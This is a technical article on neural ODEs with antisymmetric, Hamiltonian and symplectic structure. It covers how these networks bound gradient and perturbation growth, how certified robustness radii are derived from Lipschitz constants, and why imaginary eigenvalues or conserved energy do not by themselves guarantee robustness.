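# Hamiltonian, antisymmetric and symplectic neural ODEs: stability without contraction

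## Neural ODEs, input perturbations and what a robustness certificate needs

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a neural network whose internal state changes continuously under a learned differential equation, rather than passing through a fixed stack of layers. Some neural ODEs borrow their equations from mechanics. Antisymmetric networks keep certain eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, as in a frictionless oscillation. Hamiltonian networks conserve an energy, and symplectic methods turn them into layers with the same geometric structure. These designs help preserve training signals through many layers, and their inventors describe them as stable. In research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, "stable" instead means that a small change in the input barely changes the output. Some researchers add damping to neural ODEs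 to achieve this second kind of stability. Whether a conservative network is also robust depends on how much a small difference between two inputs can grow as they pass through the network.

### From layers to a differential equation

In a residual network each layer adds a correction to the state instead of replacing it. If y_j is the state after j layers and θ_j stands for the trainable parameters of the next one, the rule is

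y_{j+1} = y_j + h f(y_j, θ_j).

The original residual networks had no factor h. Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, put it in so that they could read the rule as Euler's method, the simplest recipe for solving a differential equation numerically: find the slope at the current point and go a short distance h along it. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, took the limit of many layers and small steps and arrived at

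dy/dt = f(y(t), t, θ), for t from 0 to T.

The input sets y(0), a numerical solver computes y(T), and a last layer, the read-out, turns y(T) into one score per class. The final time T takes the place of depth. The function f is a small network, in the simplest case σ(Ay + b), with a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function σ applied to each component. The flow map is the function that takes y(0) to y(T).

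Any guarantee must account for both the input layer and the solver. Many neural ODEs have an input layer that converts the image into y(0), and its amplification multiplies that of the flow. The distances below are measured in y(0). A property of the differential equation may also not survive discretization by the solver. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) gives the example dy/dt = −y. Its exact solutions always move closer together, but an Euler layer with step size h multiplies the state by 1 − h, so it pushes states apart when h is above 2.

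### One matrix for gradients and for perturbations

Let the starting state move by a small vector δ(0), and let δ(t) be the gap between the old trajectory and the new one. The gap changes at the rate f(y + δ, t) − f(y, t), which to first order is Jac(t)δ, where the Jacobian Jac(t) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to the state. This equation is linear in δ, so a single matrix carries every small initial gap forward: δ(t) = Φ(t)δ(0), with

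dΦ/dt = Jac(t)Φ, Φ(0) = I.

The sensitivity matrix Φ(t) is the derivative of y(t) with respect to y(0). Its norm ‖Φ(t)‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and therefore the worst amplification of an infinitesimal perturbation to y(0). For a later starting time s, the sensitivity matrix is Φ(t, s), the derivative of y(t) with respect to y(s).

Training uses this matrix in transposed form. A training algorithm lowers a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong the output is, by moving each parameter against the gradient of ℓ. A parameter that acts at time s influences the loss only by way of the state at that time, so its gradient contains the factor

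∂ℓ/∂y(s) = Φ(T, s)ᵀ ∂ℓ/∂y(T).

Chen and colleagues call this vector the adjoint, a, and compute it by solving da/dt = −Jacᵀa backward from T. In a layered network, Φ(T, s) is a product of layer Jacobians. A matrix and its transpose have the same norm, so the norm of Φ(T, s) limits both how much an input perturbation can grow from s to T and how much a gradient can grow from T back to s.

Galimberti, Furieri and colleagues (2021), in *Hamiltonian Deep Neural Networks Guaranteeing Non-vanishing Gradients by Design*, describe the two classic failures of deep training in terms of this norm. When it is very small, the gradients of early layers vanish and training stops before reaching an optimum. Gradients explode when it is very large, making the updates erratic or causing them to overflow the computer's number format. Ehrhardt and colleagues demonstrated the effect of vanishing gradients in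 a toy experiment. They trained a plain twelve-layer network, without residual connections, to separate two classes of points in the plane. Its Jacobian norms shrank from layer to layer, and it reached 51% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. A two-layer version reached 79% and a twelve-layer residual network 100%.

Haber and Ruthotto already rightly read an exploding gradient as a sign that the output is unstable with respect to the input, but trainability and robustness require different bounds on Φ. Avoiding vanishing gradients requires a lower bound on ‖Φ(T, s)‖, while robustness requires an upper bound on ‖Φ(T, 0)‖, and proving the first does not help prove the second. An upper bound can help with both training and robustness. In *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022) bound the sensitivity matrix once, conclude that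 gradients cannot explode, and then set s = 0 to limit the effect of input noise. A robustness guarantee also has to cover every input that an attacker might choose, whereas gradients concern only the trajectories that the training data follow.

### The certified radius

The Lipschitz constant L of the flow map is the largest factor by which the map can enlarge the distance between any two starting states. It equals the supremum of ‖Φ(T)‖ over all starting states, which follows from adding up the infinitesimal stretches along the straight line between two states.

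From L to a guarantee is a short step when the read-out is linear. Let class i receive the score z_i = w_i·y(T) + b_i, and let k be the class with the highest score. If the input moves by δ, the final state moves by some vector Δ no longer than L‖δ‖. The lead of class k over class i then changes by (w_k − w_i)·Δ, which is at most ‖w_k − w_i‖ L ‖δ‖ in size. As long as this is less than the lead itself, for every rival class, the prediction stands. So no perturbation shorter than

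r = min over i ≠ k of (z_k − z_i) / (L ‖w_k − w_i‖)

can change the predicted class. This r is the certified radius, and Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state the condition in this form. With a lead of 3 and weight vectors 1.5 apart, a flow map with L = 1 yields a radius of 2. With L = 20 the radius falls to 0.1.

Cruder versions are in common use. One sets the radius to the lead over the runner-up divided by √2 L_net, where L_net is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, including the read-out. The certificate theorem of Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, reduces to this for Euclidean distances, and Ehrhardt and colleagues use the more cautious factor 2 instead of √2. The method in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) avoids the general factor √2 by bounding the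 difference between each pair of class scores directly. How the Lipschitz constants are estimated also matters. In the same paper's experiment on the MNIST handwritten digits, a naive estimate certified barely one percent of the test images at a radius of 1.58, while an improved estimation algorithm certified a significant portion.

The radius r depends on the ratio of lead to L, so reducing L doesn't increase r if the leads shrink in proportion. For example, the equation dy/dt = −y multiplies L by e^(−T), but with zero biases it also multiplies every lead by e^(−T), so r doesn't change. A cap on L also prevents a network from approximating some functions closely. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) gives the example of f(x) = 10x, which no network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 5 can approximate to arbitrary accuracy.

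A single run of the network gives every term in the formula except L, which needs a proven upper bound. If the estimate of L is too low, r is too large and the guarantee is false. Sampling many inputs and recording the steepest slope is therefore not enough, because it gives only a lower bound on L. Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that small gradients have given a false sense of security before, and that approximations of the local Lipschitz constant do not provide a certificate. Withstanding many attacks does not provide one either, because a stronger attack may succeed. Brau and colleagues treat robustness and certifiability as logically independent. A network may be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a linear classifier, which is trivial to certify, may have margins too small for its certificates to be useful.

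Valid upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant L are easy to compute but often loose. Every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite L, and the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on it. For an ordinary trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues reported that their computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find, so the certified radii may have been up to about 40 times smaller than the exact constant would have allowed. A large radius shows that a prediction is stable, but as Brau and colleagues stress, a stable prediction can be wrong throughout the certified ball. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a chosen size.

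### The logarithmic norm

For a neural ODE, L can be bounded from the right-hand side f without solving the equation. The older method, which *Ortho-ODE* (2023) uses, is Grönwall's inequality. It gives L ≤ e^(MT), where M is the Lipschitz constant of f. M measures how fast the velocity changes from one state to the next, but not whether neighbouring trajectories approach each other or separate, so the bound is the same in both cases. For dy/dt = −y and T = 3, Grönwall's bound is e³, about 20, while the true value of L is e^(−3), about 0.05.

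The logarithmic norm repairs this. In the Euclidean case it is

μ(A) = the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2,

the symmetric part of A. In spite of its name it can be negative. To see why it controls growth, differentiate the squared length of a small gap δ:

d‖δ‖²/dt = 2 δᵀ Jac δ = δᵀ(Jac + Jacᵀ)δ ≤ 2 μ(Jac) ‖δ‖².

Hence the logarithm of ‖δ‖ grows at a rate of at most μ(Jac(t)). Integration from 0 to T gives ‖δ(T)‖ ≤ exp(∫μ dt)‖δ(0)‖, and since this holds for every initial gap,

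‖Φ(T)‖ ≤ exp(∫ μ(Jac(t)) dt), with the integral from 0 to T.

The bound so far covers only the neighbourhood of one trajectory. For a certificate, μ(Jac) must stay below some number ν at every state that any trajectory between two inputs might visit, and then L ≤ e^(νT). Ehrhardt and colleagues derive the same growth factor for gaps of any size. De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) classify networks by the sign of ν in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*: with ν negative all distances shrink, with ν = 0 none can grow, and with a small positive ν they grow by a moderate and known factor. For f = σ(Ay + b) the Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes. Those slopes change with the input, so the certificate must use the worst case of μ(DA) over all admissible D. If an attacker can change each pixel by only a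 limited amount, the appropriate norm is the largest-component norm. Its μ has a different formula, which *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017) lists beside the Euclidean one.

According to *Contractivity of neural ODEs* (2024), such a uniform condition appears to be the only way to guarantee a bound on the differences between solutions. The condition is sufficient, but the resulting bound can be loose. For example, if dy/dt = Ay and A has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1), then μ(A) = 4. The bound for T = 1 is e⁴, about 55, but the actual value of ‖Φ(1)‖ is about 3.7. The bound is loose here because the difference between solutions soon turns away from the fixed direction of fastest growth.

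### Four properties called stability

Both eigenvalues of that matrix are −1, so the system is stable by the criterion most often quoted for deep networks. Haber and Ruthotto call a neural ODE stable if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a positive real part, provided that the weights change slowly enough with t. This condition constrains the Jacobian at each moment but does not guarantee that the state stays bounded. In the system dy₁/dt = y₂, dy₂/dt = 0, both eigenvalues are zero, yet |y₁| grows without limit whenever y₂ ≠ 0.

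Lyapunov stability is a property of an equilibrium, a state at which f = 0. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close for all time. For example, a frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is at a stable equilibrium, because after a light push it swings in a small arc forever. The upright position is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because even the lightest push topples the pendulum.

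A network may instead have bounded trajectories. The equation dy/dt = y − y³ has this property, since every solution settles at −1, 0 or 1. But two solutions that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up almost 2 apart.

In the definition that Zakwan and colleagues use, a system is contracting if there are constants C and ρ > 0 such that the distance between any two trajectories at time t is at most Ce^(−ρt) times their initial distance. The equation dy/dt = −y contracts with C = 1, so its trajectories approach each other from the start. The system whose matrix has the entry 10 also contracts, but only with a C well above 1, which allows the growth to 3.7.

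The flow affects a certified radius only through L, which is defined by comparing pairs of trajectories, started anywhere in the state space, at one finite time T. Which of these properties bound L, and which of those bounds can be computed from the weights?

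## The view that imaginary eigenvalues make a deep network stable

The condition on eigenvalues is the easiest of these properties to build into the weights. The reasoning starts from the equation dy/dt = λy, where λ is complex. After time t, the distance between two solutions has been multiplied by e^(Re(λ)t), so it grows if the real part of λ is positive, shrinks if it is negative and stays the same if it is zero. Haber and Ruthotto applied this to the eigenvalues of a deep network's Jacobian and concluded that all the real parts should be close to zero.

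### Amplification, loss and rotation

A network whose eigenvalues have positive real parts amplifies signals without bound. Noise in the input grows too and can change the label, so Haber and Ruthotto expect such a network to do poorly on new data even if it fits the training data. With strongly negative real parts, the states of all inputs converge, and the read-out can no longer separate the classes. They compare training such a network to running heat flow backwards, because the differences it has to learn from have almost disappeared and the gradients vanish. They concede that moderate decay may help with noisy inputs by damping rapid oscillations, but they object to decay so strong that it also erases the differences that matter.

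Their example uses three networks with two-dimensional states, each with ten identical layers, tanh activation, step size h = 0.1 and no bias. The last column below gives the factor by which the ten layers would multiply the length of an eigenvector if there were no tanh.

| Weight matrix (rows) | Eigenvalues | Effect on the states | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₊: (2, −2), (0, 2) | 2, 2 | They move away from the origin and from each other | 6.2 |
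| K₋: (−2, 0), (2, −2) | −2, −2 | They collapse towards the origin | 0.11 |
| K₀: (0, −1), (1, 0) | i, −i | They rotate about the origin | 1.05 |

Under K₊, the starting points (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) move off in opposite directions. Haber and Ruthotto recommend K₀ because it rotates the states, which preserves the distances between them.

The weights must also change slowly from layer to layer. Haber and Ruthotto illustrate this with a deep network in which one layer rotates the features by 90 degrees while its neighbours leave them unchanged. Removing a single layer from a deep network should hardly affect the output, but removing this one would change it drastically. They therefore add the penalty (1/2h) Σ‖K_j − K_{j−1}‖² to the training loss, where K_j is the weight matrix of layer j. The penalty discourages rapid changes in the weights but sets no limit on them. Even with constant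 weights, the Jacobian can change quickly because the activation slopes depend on the state.

Haber and Ruthotto then apply the condition to the weight matrix instead of the Jacobian, on the grounds that the slopes are never negative. This step is valid for antisymmetric matrices but not for matrices in general. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2, −2) has eigenvalues with real part −0.5. Multiplying its rows by slopes of 1 and 0.1 changes the second row to (0.2, −0.2) and raises the real parts to +0.4.

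### The antisymmetric layer

For any square matrix K, the difference A = K − Kᵀ is antisymmetric. Haber and Ruthotto use it to remove the real parts by construction:

dy/dt = σ((K − Kᵀ)y + b).

Training can change K freely, and A stays antisymmetric. But antisymmetry restricts the choice of weights, because for a state with n components A has only n(n − 1)/2 independent entries.

Without the activation function, this equation rotates differences between states. The difference δ between two states follows dδ/dt = Aδ. Because A is antisymmetric, δᵀAδ = δᵀAᵀδ = −δᵀAδ, so δᵀAδ is zero and δ keeps its length. The flow map is therefore an isometry, with Lipschitz constant L = 1. Ruseckas (2019), in *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks*, compares the state to the velocity of a particle in a related equation where the weights act on the state directly. The symmetric part of the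 weight matrix then acts as friction or gain, while the antisymmetric part acts as a magnetic field, which bends the particle's path without changing its kinetic energy.

With the activation function in place the Jacobian is DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes. This product is in general no longer antisymmetric, but its eigenvalues are still imaginary. If all slopes are positive, as they are for tanh, then D^½ has an inverse and

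D^(−½) (DA) D^½ = D^½ A D^½.

The matrix on the right is antisymmetric, because its transpose is D^½AᵀD^½ = −D^½AD^½. It is also similar to DA, so the two have the same eigenvalues. These are imaginary because every real antisymmetric matrix S has only imaginary eigenvalues. To prove this, suppose Sv = λv with v nonzero. Multiplying on the left by v*, the conjugate transpose of v, gives v*Sv = λ‖v‖². The left side is imaginary because taking its conjugate transpose negates it. Since ‖v‖² is real and positive, λ is imaginary.

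The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope there is zero, and D^½ then has no inverse. The result still holds because swapping two square factors does not change the eigenvalues of their product, so D^½ · (D^½A) has the same eigenvalues as (D^½A) · D^½. However, similar matrices can have different norms, so the proof does not show that gaps keep their length with the activation function.

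*Generative System Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) analyzes single trajectories in two dimensions. For tanh, no bias and a matrix A with rows (0, −ω) and (ω, 0), it shows that cosh(ωy₁)·cosh(ωy₂) stays constant along every solution. The trajectories are therefore closed loops. They are nearly circular close to the origin, where tanh is almost linear, and approach a diamond shape far from it.

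Restricting the weights to be antisymmetric did not reduce accuracy in Haber and Ruthotto's experiments. On the MNIST digits, a 16-layer antisymmetric network had a validation error of 1.38%, compared with 1.53% for an ordinary residual network. On a synthetic problem with five classes in the plane, both networks reached about 98.8% accuracy with 1,024 layers. These experiments used clean inputs, so they tested whether the restricted network can still learn, but not how it responds to perturbations.

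### Why forward Euler needs damping

A layered network follows the rotation only approximately. An Euler step moves the state along the tangent to its circle and ends slightly outside the circle. For dy/dt = Ay the new state is y + hAy, and since y and Ay are perpendicular,

‖y + hAy‖² = ‖y‖² + h²‖Ay‖².

If A rotates the plane with frequency ω, then ‖Ay‖ = ω‖y‖, and each step multiplies the length by √(1 + h²ω²). With ω = 1 and h = 0.1, this factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, which compounds to about 145 over 1,000 steps. The distance between any two states grows by the same factor, so the network has L ≈ 145, while the exact flow map it approximates has L = 1. A step size of 0.01 reduces the growth over the same total time to a factor of 1.65 but requires 10,000 layers.

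Haber and Ruthotto instead subtract a small multiple of the identity matrix. Apart from a factor of ½ in front of the matrix, their layer is

y_{j+1} = y_j + h σ((K_j − K_jᵀ − γI)y_j + b_j).

To find the smallest sufficient γ, drop the activation function again. A rotation of frequency ω then has the complex growth factor 1 − hγ + ihω per step, and its absolute value is at most 1 if

(1 − hγ)² + h²ω² ≤ 1.

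The smallest γ that satisfies this is

γ = (1 − √(1 − h²ω²)) / h, which is about hω²/2 for small steps.

For ω = 1 and h = 0.1 it is 0.0501. No γ suffices if hω is greater than 1.

A large antisymmetric matrix contains rotations of many frequencies. The fastest one determines γ, and all components that rotate more slowly shrink. A component along a direction that A does not rotate is multiplied by 1 − hγ at each step, which in this example leaves 0.7% of its length after 1,000 steps. Every antisymmetric matrix of odd size has such a direction. A deeper network therefore again retains less of its input, though the loss is less severe than under K₋.

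Haber and Ruthotto introduced this damping, which they call diffusion, to stabilize the discretization. They say small values of γ might also improve robustness to noise and large ones can make the learning problem ill-posed, but they derive no robustness bound from γ. The smallest γ that stops growth under Euler's method only keeps the fastest rotation at constant length, whereas a robustness certificate needs enough damping to offset every way in which a gap can grow. Because γ is inside σ, it also loses its effect wherever the slopes of σ approach zero.

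### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and updates its state with the same weights at every step. Training it on a sequence of 1,000 elements therefore involves gradients through 1,000 layers. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AntisymmetricRNN*, adapted the antisymmetric layer to this setting. If x_t is the element that arrives at step t, the update is

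y_t = y_{t−1} + h tanh((W − Wᵀ − γI)y_{t−1} + Vx_t + b),

where W, V and b are trainable. In a second version, a gate multiplies each component of the tanh term by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from y_{t−1} and x_t.

In their argument for stable gradients, Chang and colleagues treat the Jacobian as nearly constant. The sensitivity matrix is then e^(Jac·t), and imaginary eigenvalues keep its size roughly constant. They support this assumption by noting that the slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1. This bounds the Jacobian, but it can still change quickly, since each new x_t can push a component from the steep part of tanh to the flat part. Their definition of stability, which extends Lyapunov stability from equilibria to arbitrary solutions, is also too weak for a certificate, because it does not limit the ratio of the later distance between two solutions to their initial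 distance.

The experiments test memory. Chang and colleagues fed images into the network as sequences and had it classify each image after the last step. An MNIST image becomes 784 steps of one pixel each, in the normal order or in a fixed shuffled order. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, becomes 1,024 steps. In the hardest task, the network receives the 32 rows of a CIFAR-10 image, then 968 steps of random noise, and must then classify the image. Chang and colleagues compare their network with the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with several gates.

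| Test accuracy | LSTM | Antisymmetric | Antisymmetric with gate | Gate, unrestricted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel by pixel | 97.3% | 98.0% | 98.8% | not tested |
| MNIST, shuffled pixels | 92.6% | 95.8% | 93.1% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 59.7% | 58.7% | 62.2% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10, then noise | 11.6% | 48.3% | 54.7% | 46.2% |

On MNIST the antisymmetric networks had about 10,000 parameters and the LSTM 68,000. The LSTM's 11.6% in the last row is barely better than guessing, but the network with unrestricted weights reached 46.2% there, using the same gate and small additive updates as the antisymmetric network. Most of the advantage over the LSTM therefore comes from the form of the update, and the antisymmetric weights add 8.5 points. The noise in this task comes after the image and leaves it intact, so the result demonstrates long memory but does not measure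 robustness to a perturbed image.

Chang and colleagues also varied γ from 0.001 to 10 and the sequence length from 100 to 800, and computed the eigenvalues of the derivative of the last state with respect to the first. The LSTM's eigenvalues fell quickly to zero as the sequences became longer. The antisymmetric network's eigenvalues stayed centred on 1 over a broad range of γ, but vanished when γ was large.

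A small simulation in the same paper shows how damping and the activation function interact. Chang and colleagues rotated two-dimensional states with frequency 2 and step size 0.1. Without damping the states spiralled outwards, and with γ = 0.15 they kept a constant distance from the origin. The linear formula gives a minimum γ of 0.202, so with γ = 0.15 a very small state would still grow by about half a percent per step. Their states started farther out, between 0.5 and 0.9 from the origin, where tanh flattens and the Euler error is smaller.

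*Constructing Gradient Controllable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2019) objects that no rule was known for choosing h and γ so that gradients neither explode nor vanish, that learning is very sensitive to both, and that finding good values takes a dense grid search. Part of the difficulty is that the formula for the smallest γ contains the highest frequency in W − Wᵀ, which changes during training while h and γ stay fixed. Chang and colleagues had themselves searched over three step sizes and four values of γ.

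A better solver makes γ unnecessary. *Bridging Expressivity and Scalability with Adaptive Unitary SSMs* (2025) presents a state-space model, which is a sequence model with a linear state update, that multiplies the state by the matrix exponential e^(hA) at each step. If A is antisymmetric, this matrix is orthogonal and preserves lengths exactly, whatever the step size. A depends on the current input, so the speed of rotation can change abruptly from step to step. Lengths are still preserved, because a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so A no longer has to change slowly. The guarantee covers differences between states under the same inputs. If an attacker alters the inputs, the rotations change too, and orthogonality does not limit by how much.

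### Graph networks

In a graph network each node has a state, and every layer updates it from the node's own state and those of its neighbours. Information thus needs at least as many layers as there are edges on its way, and much of it may be lost as the nodes compress it into states of fixed size. Gravina, Bacciu and Gallicchio (2022), in *Anti-Symmetric DGN*, tried to prevent this loss with antisymmetric weights. For node u the layer is

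y_u ← y_u + h σ((W − Wᵀ − γI)y_u + m_u + b),

where m_u combines the neighbours' states. In the simplest version, m_u is the sum of Vy_j over all neighbours j, with a second trainable matrix V.

They tested the design on random graphs of 25 to 35 nodes, with three tasks that depend on distant nodes: predicting the shortest paths from a given node, each node's eccentricity (its distance to the farthest other node) and the diameter of the whole graph. Its mean squared error was lower than that of the best of seven other graph networks, by a factor of about 190 for shortest paths, 12 for the diameter and 2.3 for eccentricity. On five common node-classification datasets, where distant nodes matter less, the antisymmetric network led by about half a point or less on three and trailed by a similar margin on the other two. On one of these datasets, a network of co-authors in computer science, it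 kept its accuracy with up to 30 layers, while four standard graph networks lost between 24.5% and 78.2% of accuracy as layers were added.

Gravina and colleagues expect a stable network to be robust to perturbations of the node features as well, but their eigenvalue proof covers only the derivative of a node's update with respect to that node's own state, not the influence of its neighbours. For two connected nodes with no activation function, bias or damping, and with V = vI where v > 0, each node's own Jacobian is A = W − Wᵀ, which has imaginary eigenvalues. But the sum of the two states, y, follows dy/dt = (A + vI)y and grows like e^(vt). With v = 0.1 and T = 20, it grows by a factor of 7.4.

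A second version of m_u also includes the node's own state. For this version, Gravina and colleagues show that the eigenvalues of the node's Jacobian lie within ‖V‖/d_u of the imaginary axis, where d_u is the number of neighbours, counting the node itself. They infer that amplification is moderate at most. But training does not restrict V, and even a small positive real part causes growth that compounds with depth.

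Hariri, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Return of ChebNet*, extended the constraint to the whole graph. ChebNet is an early graph network whose layers apply polynomials of the graph Laplacian L_G, a symmetric matrix that encodes which nodes are connected. A polynomial of degree p reaches nodes up to p edges away in a single layer, but Hariri and colleagues prove that the expected amplification of a layer increases with p. Their remedy is the equation

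dX/dt = Σ T_k(L_G) X W_k, with the sum from k = 0 to p,

where the rows of X are the node states, T_k is the k-th Chebyshev polynomial and every W_k is antisymmetric. The Jacobian is then a sum of Kronecker products, large matrices made up of all products of an entry of W_kᵀ with an entry of T_k(L_G). A Kronecker product of an antisymmetric and a symmetric matrix is antisymmetric, so the eigenvalues for the entire graph are imaginary. In this linear equation the flow map is even an isometry. *S³GNN* (2026) uses the same argument for a model that combines messages between neighbours with global mixing.

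For their layers, Hariri and colleagues return to forward Euler and replace W_k by W_k − W_kᵀ − γI. The γ term does not always damp the signal here, because it multiplies the sum of the polynomials, which can be negative. With p = 3 and a Laplacian eigenvalue of ¼, the sum is 1 + 0.25 − 0.875 − 0.6875 = −0.3125, so subtracting γ times the sum adds growth to that component of the signal.

Antisymmetric weights do not suit every part of a graph network. *Early-Exit Graph Neural Networks* (2025) needs an energy that falls from layer to layer and controls how strongly neighbouring states attract or repel each other. An antisymmetric matrix A cannot supply this energy directly, because yᵀAy is zero for every state y, so the design uses a symmetric matrix for this part. *TwinS-GCN* (2026) considers antisymmetric weights within each node together with a new filter that carries information between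 nodes. Each is non-dissipative on its own, but according to the paper it is "not immediate" that the combination is. The growth in the two-node example came entirely from the exchange between the nodes.

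## The view that a network should conserve energy

Imaginary eigenvalues constrain the Jacobian only at each moment, whereas a conservation law holds along an entire trajectory. Haber and Ruthotto had already modeled some of their networks on mechanics and called them Hamiltonian-inspired, but they didn't give an energy that these networks conserve. Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021) gave one in *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* and described the antisymmetric networks with the same equation. In a follow-up paper, Galimberti and colleagues proved that gradients cannot vanish in a broad class of such networks at any depth.

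### Hamilton's equations as a network

Mechanics describes a system by its positions q, its momenta p and a single function H(p, q), the Hamiltonian, which is usually the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q, dq/dt = ∂H/∂p.

For a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, H = ½(p² + q²), the sum of kinetic and elastic energy. The equations become dp/dt = −q and dq/dt = p, so the state travels around a circle in the plane of p and q. Stacking p and q into one vector y turns the two equations into one,

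dy/dt = J∇H(y), where J has the block rows (0, −I) and (I, 0).

This J is antisymmetric, and that alone makes H constant:

dH/dt = ∇Hᵀ (dy/dt) = ∇Hᵀ J ∇H = 0,

since vᵀJv is zero for every vector v. Any other antisymmetric J would do as well.

To get a neural network out of this, Galimberti and colleagues choose the energy

H(y) = Σ s(z_i), with z = Ky + b,

where s is an integral of the activation function σ. For tanh, s(z) = log cosh z. The chain rule gives ∇H = Kᵀσ(Ky + b), and the equation of motion is

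dy/dt = J Kᵀ σ(Ky + b).

K can be any square matrix, so training can change every entry. The Jacobian is J KᵀDK, where D again holds the slopes of σ. KᵀDK is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the Jacobian's eigenvalues are imaginary for the same reason as those of DA.

With tanh and constant weights, conservation of H also keeps the state bounded if K is invertible. H is a sum of nonnegative terms log cosh z_i, each at least |z_i| − log 2, so no |z_i| can exceed H + log 2. With ReLU, the state can grow without bound. For example, if K = I and b = 0 in the plane, then dp/dt = −max(q, 0) and dq/dt = max(p, 0). A state that starts with p and q positive turns until p reaches zero. After that, q stays fixed and p decreases at a constant rate forever, while H never changes.

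In a trained network the weights usually differ from layer to layer, and then H is no longer constant. The term with J still cancels, but a new one appears:

dH/dt = σ(Ky + b)ᵀ (dK/dt · y + db/dt).

If the spring's stiffness rises from 1 to 4 while the mass is at rest at q = 1, the energy jumps from 0.5 to 2. The energy of a network's state jumps in the same way when the weights change from one layer to the next. Galimberti and colleagues keep Haber and Ruthotto's penalty on weight changes, which makes these jumps smaller. Strictly speaking, each layer's differential equation conserves that layer's energy, but the network as a whole has no conserved energy.

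The antisymmetric equation dy/dt = σ(Ay + b) fits the general form with K = A and J = −A⁻¹. This J is antisymmetric because A is, and JKᵀ = −A⁻¹(−A) = I. A must be invertible, which requires the state to have an even number of components. If the number is odd, one extra component that starts at zero can be added. For the two-dimensional tanh network with frequency ω, the energy is log cosh(ωy₁) + log cosh(ωy₂), the logarithm of the product that stays constant along its closed loops. But if A varies with depth, J = −A⁻¹ varies too.

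### Symplectic layers

Forward Euler steps do not conserve H even when the weights are constant. Semi-implicit Euler, also called symplectic Euler, changes one detail: it updates p first and then uses the new p to update q. For a general K the new p appears on both sides of its own equation, so each layer would have to solve a nonlinear system. Galimberti and colleagues avoid this by making K block-diagonal, with one block K_p for the momenta and one block K_q for the positions. The energy is then a function of p plus a function of q, and with the standard J the layer reads

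p_{j+1} = p_j − h K_qᵀ σ(K_q q_j + b_q),
q_{j+1} = q_j + h K_pᵀ σ(K_p p_{j+1} + b_p),

where each layer has its own weights. The layers that Haber and Ruthotto derived from Verlet's method, a standard scheme for simulating mechanical systems, follow the same two-step pattern.

The spring shows what the change achieves. One layer gives p₁ = p₀ − hq₀ and q₁ = q₀ + hp₁ = hp₀ + (1 − h²)q₀. As a matrix acting on (p, q), the layer has rows (1, −h) and (h, 1 − h²), and its determinant is

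1 · (1 − h²) + h · h = 1

for every step size. Its two eigenvalues therefore have product 1, and their sum is 2 − h². For h between 0 and 2 this makes them a complex pair of absolute value 1, and the state stays bounded.

The matrix also limits how far the energy can move from its initial value. Substitution shows that p² + q² − hpq stays the same after every layer. For h below 2 its level curves are ellipses, and since |pq| is at most (p² + q²)/2, the energy never exceeds (2 + h)/(2 − h) times its initial value. At h = 0.1 that factor is 1.105, at any depth. Under forward Euler, length grows 145-fold over 1,000 steps, so the energy grows about 21,000-fold.

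Tapley (2024) explains in *Symplectic Neural Networks Based on Dynamical Systems* that a semi-implicit Euler step exactly follows the flow of a slightly different system, whose Hamiltonian is H plus corrections in powers of h. For the spring, the first correction is −hpq/2, which agrees with the ellipse. The series does not always converge, so a network with large steps may not conserve anything close to H.

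A determinant of 1 does not by itself keep the state bounded. At h = 3 the determinant of the spring's layer is still 1, but one eigenvalue is about −6.9, so the state grows almost sevenfold per layer. In a linear network with constant weights, h‖K_p‖‖K_q‖ < 2 is enough to prevent this growth, but the architecture does not enforce that limit during training.

### Why gradients cannot vanish

Galimberti and colleagues looked for a proof that does not depend on eigenvalues. They point out that when a network's Jacobian changes with depth, the rigorous substitutes for eigenvalues are as hard to compute as the solution itself. They instead study the sensitivity matrix directly, assuming only that the matrix J is the same at every depth.

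Let M = Φ(T, s)ᵀ be the matrix that carries a gradient from T back to s, and write S for the symmetric matrix KᵀDK, so that the Jacobian is JS. The adjoint equation then gives dM/ds = −(JS)ᵀM = SJM. Differentiating the product MᵀJM yields

d(MᵀJM)/ds = (SJM)ᵀJM + MᵀJ(SJM) = −MᵀJSJM + MᵀJSJM = 0.

At s = T no time has passed, M is the identity matrix and the product equals J. Since it never changes,

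MᵀJM = J for every s,

which is the definition of a symplectic matrix. For the standard J the forward sensitivity matrix satisfies the same equation, ΦᵀJΦ = J. Taking norms gives

‖J‖ = ‖MᵀJM‖ ≤ ‖Mᵀ‖ ‖J‖ ‖M‖ = ‖M‖² ‖J‖,

and dividing by ‖J‖ leaves ‖M‖ ≥ 1. The depth T, the matrices K, the biases and the speed at which they change appear nowhere in the result.

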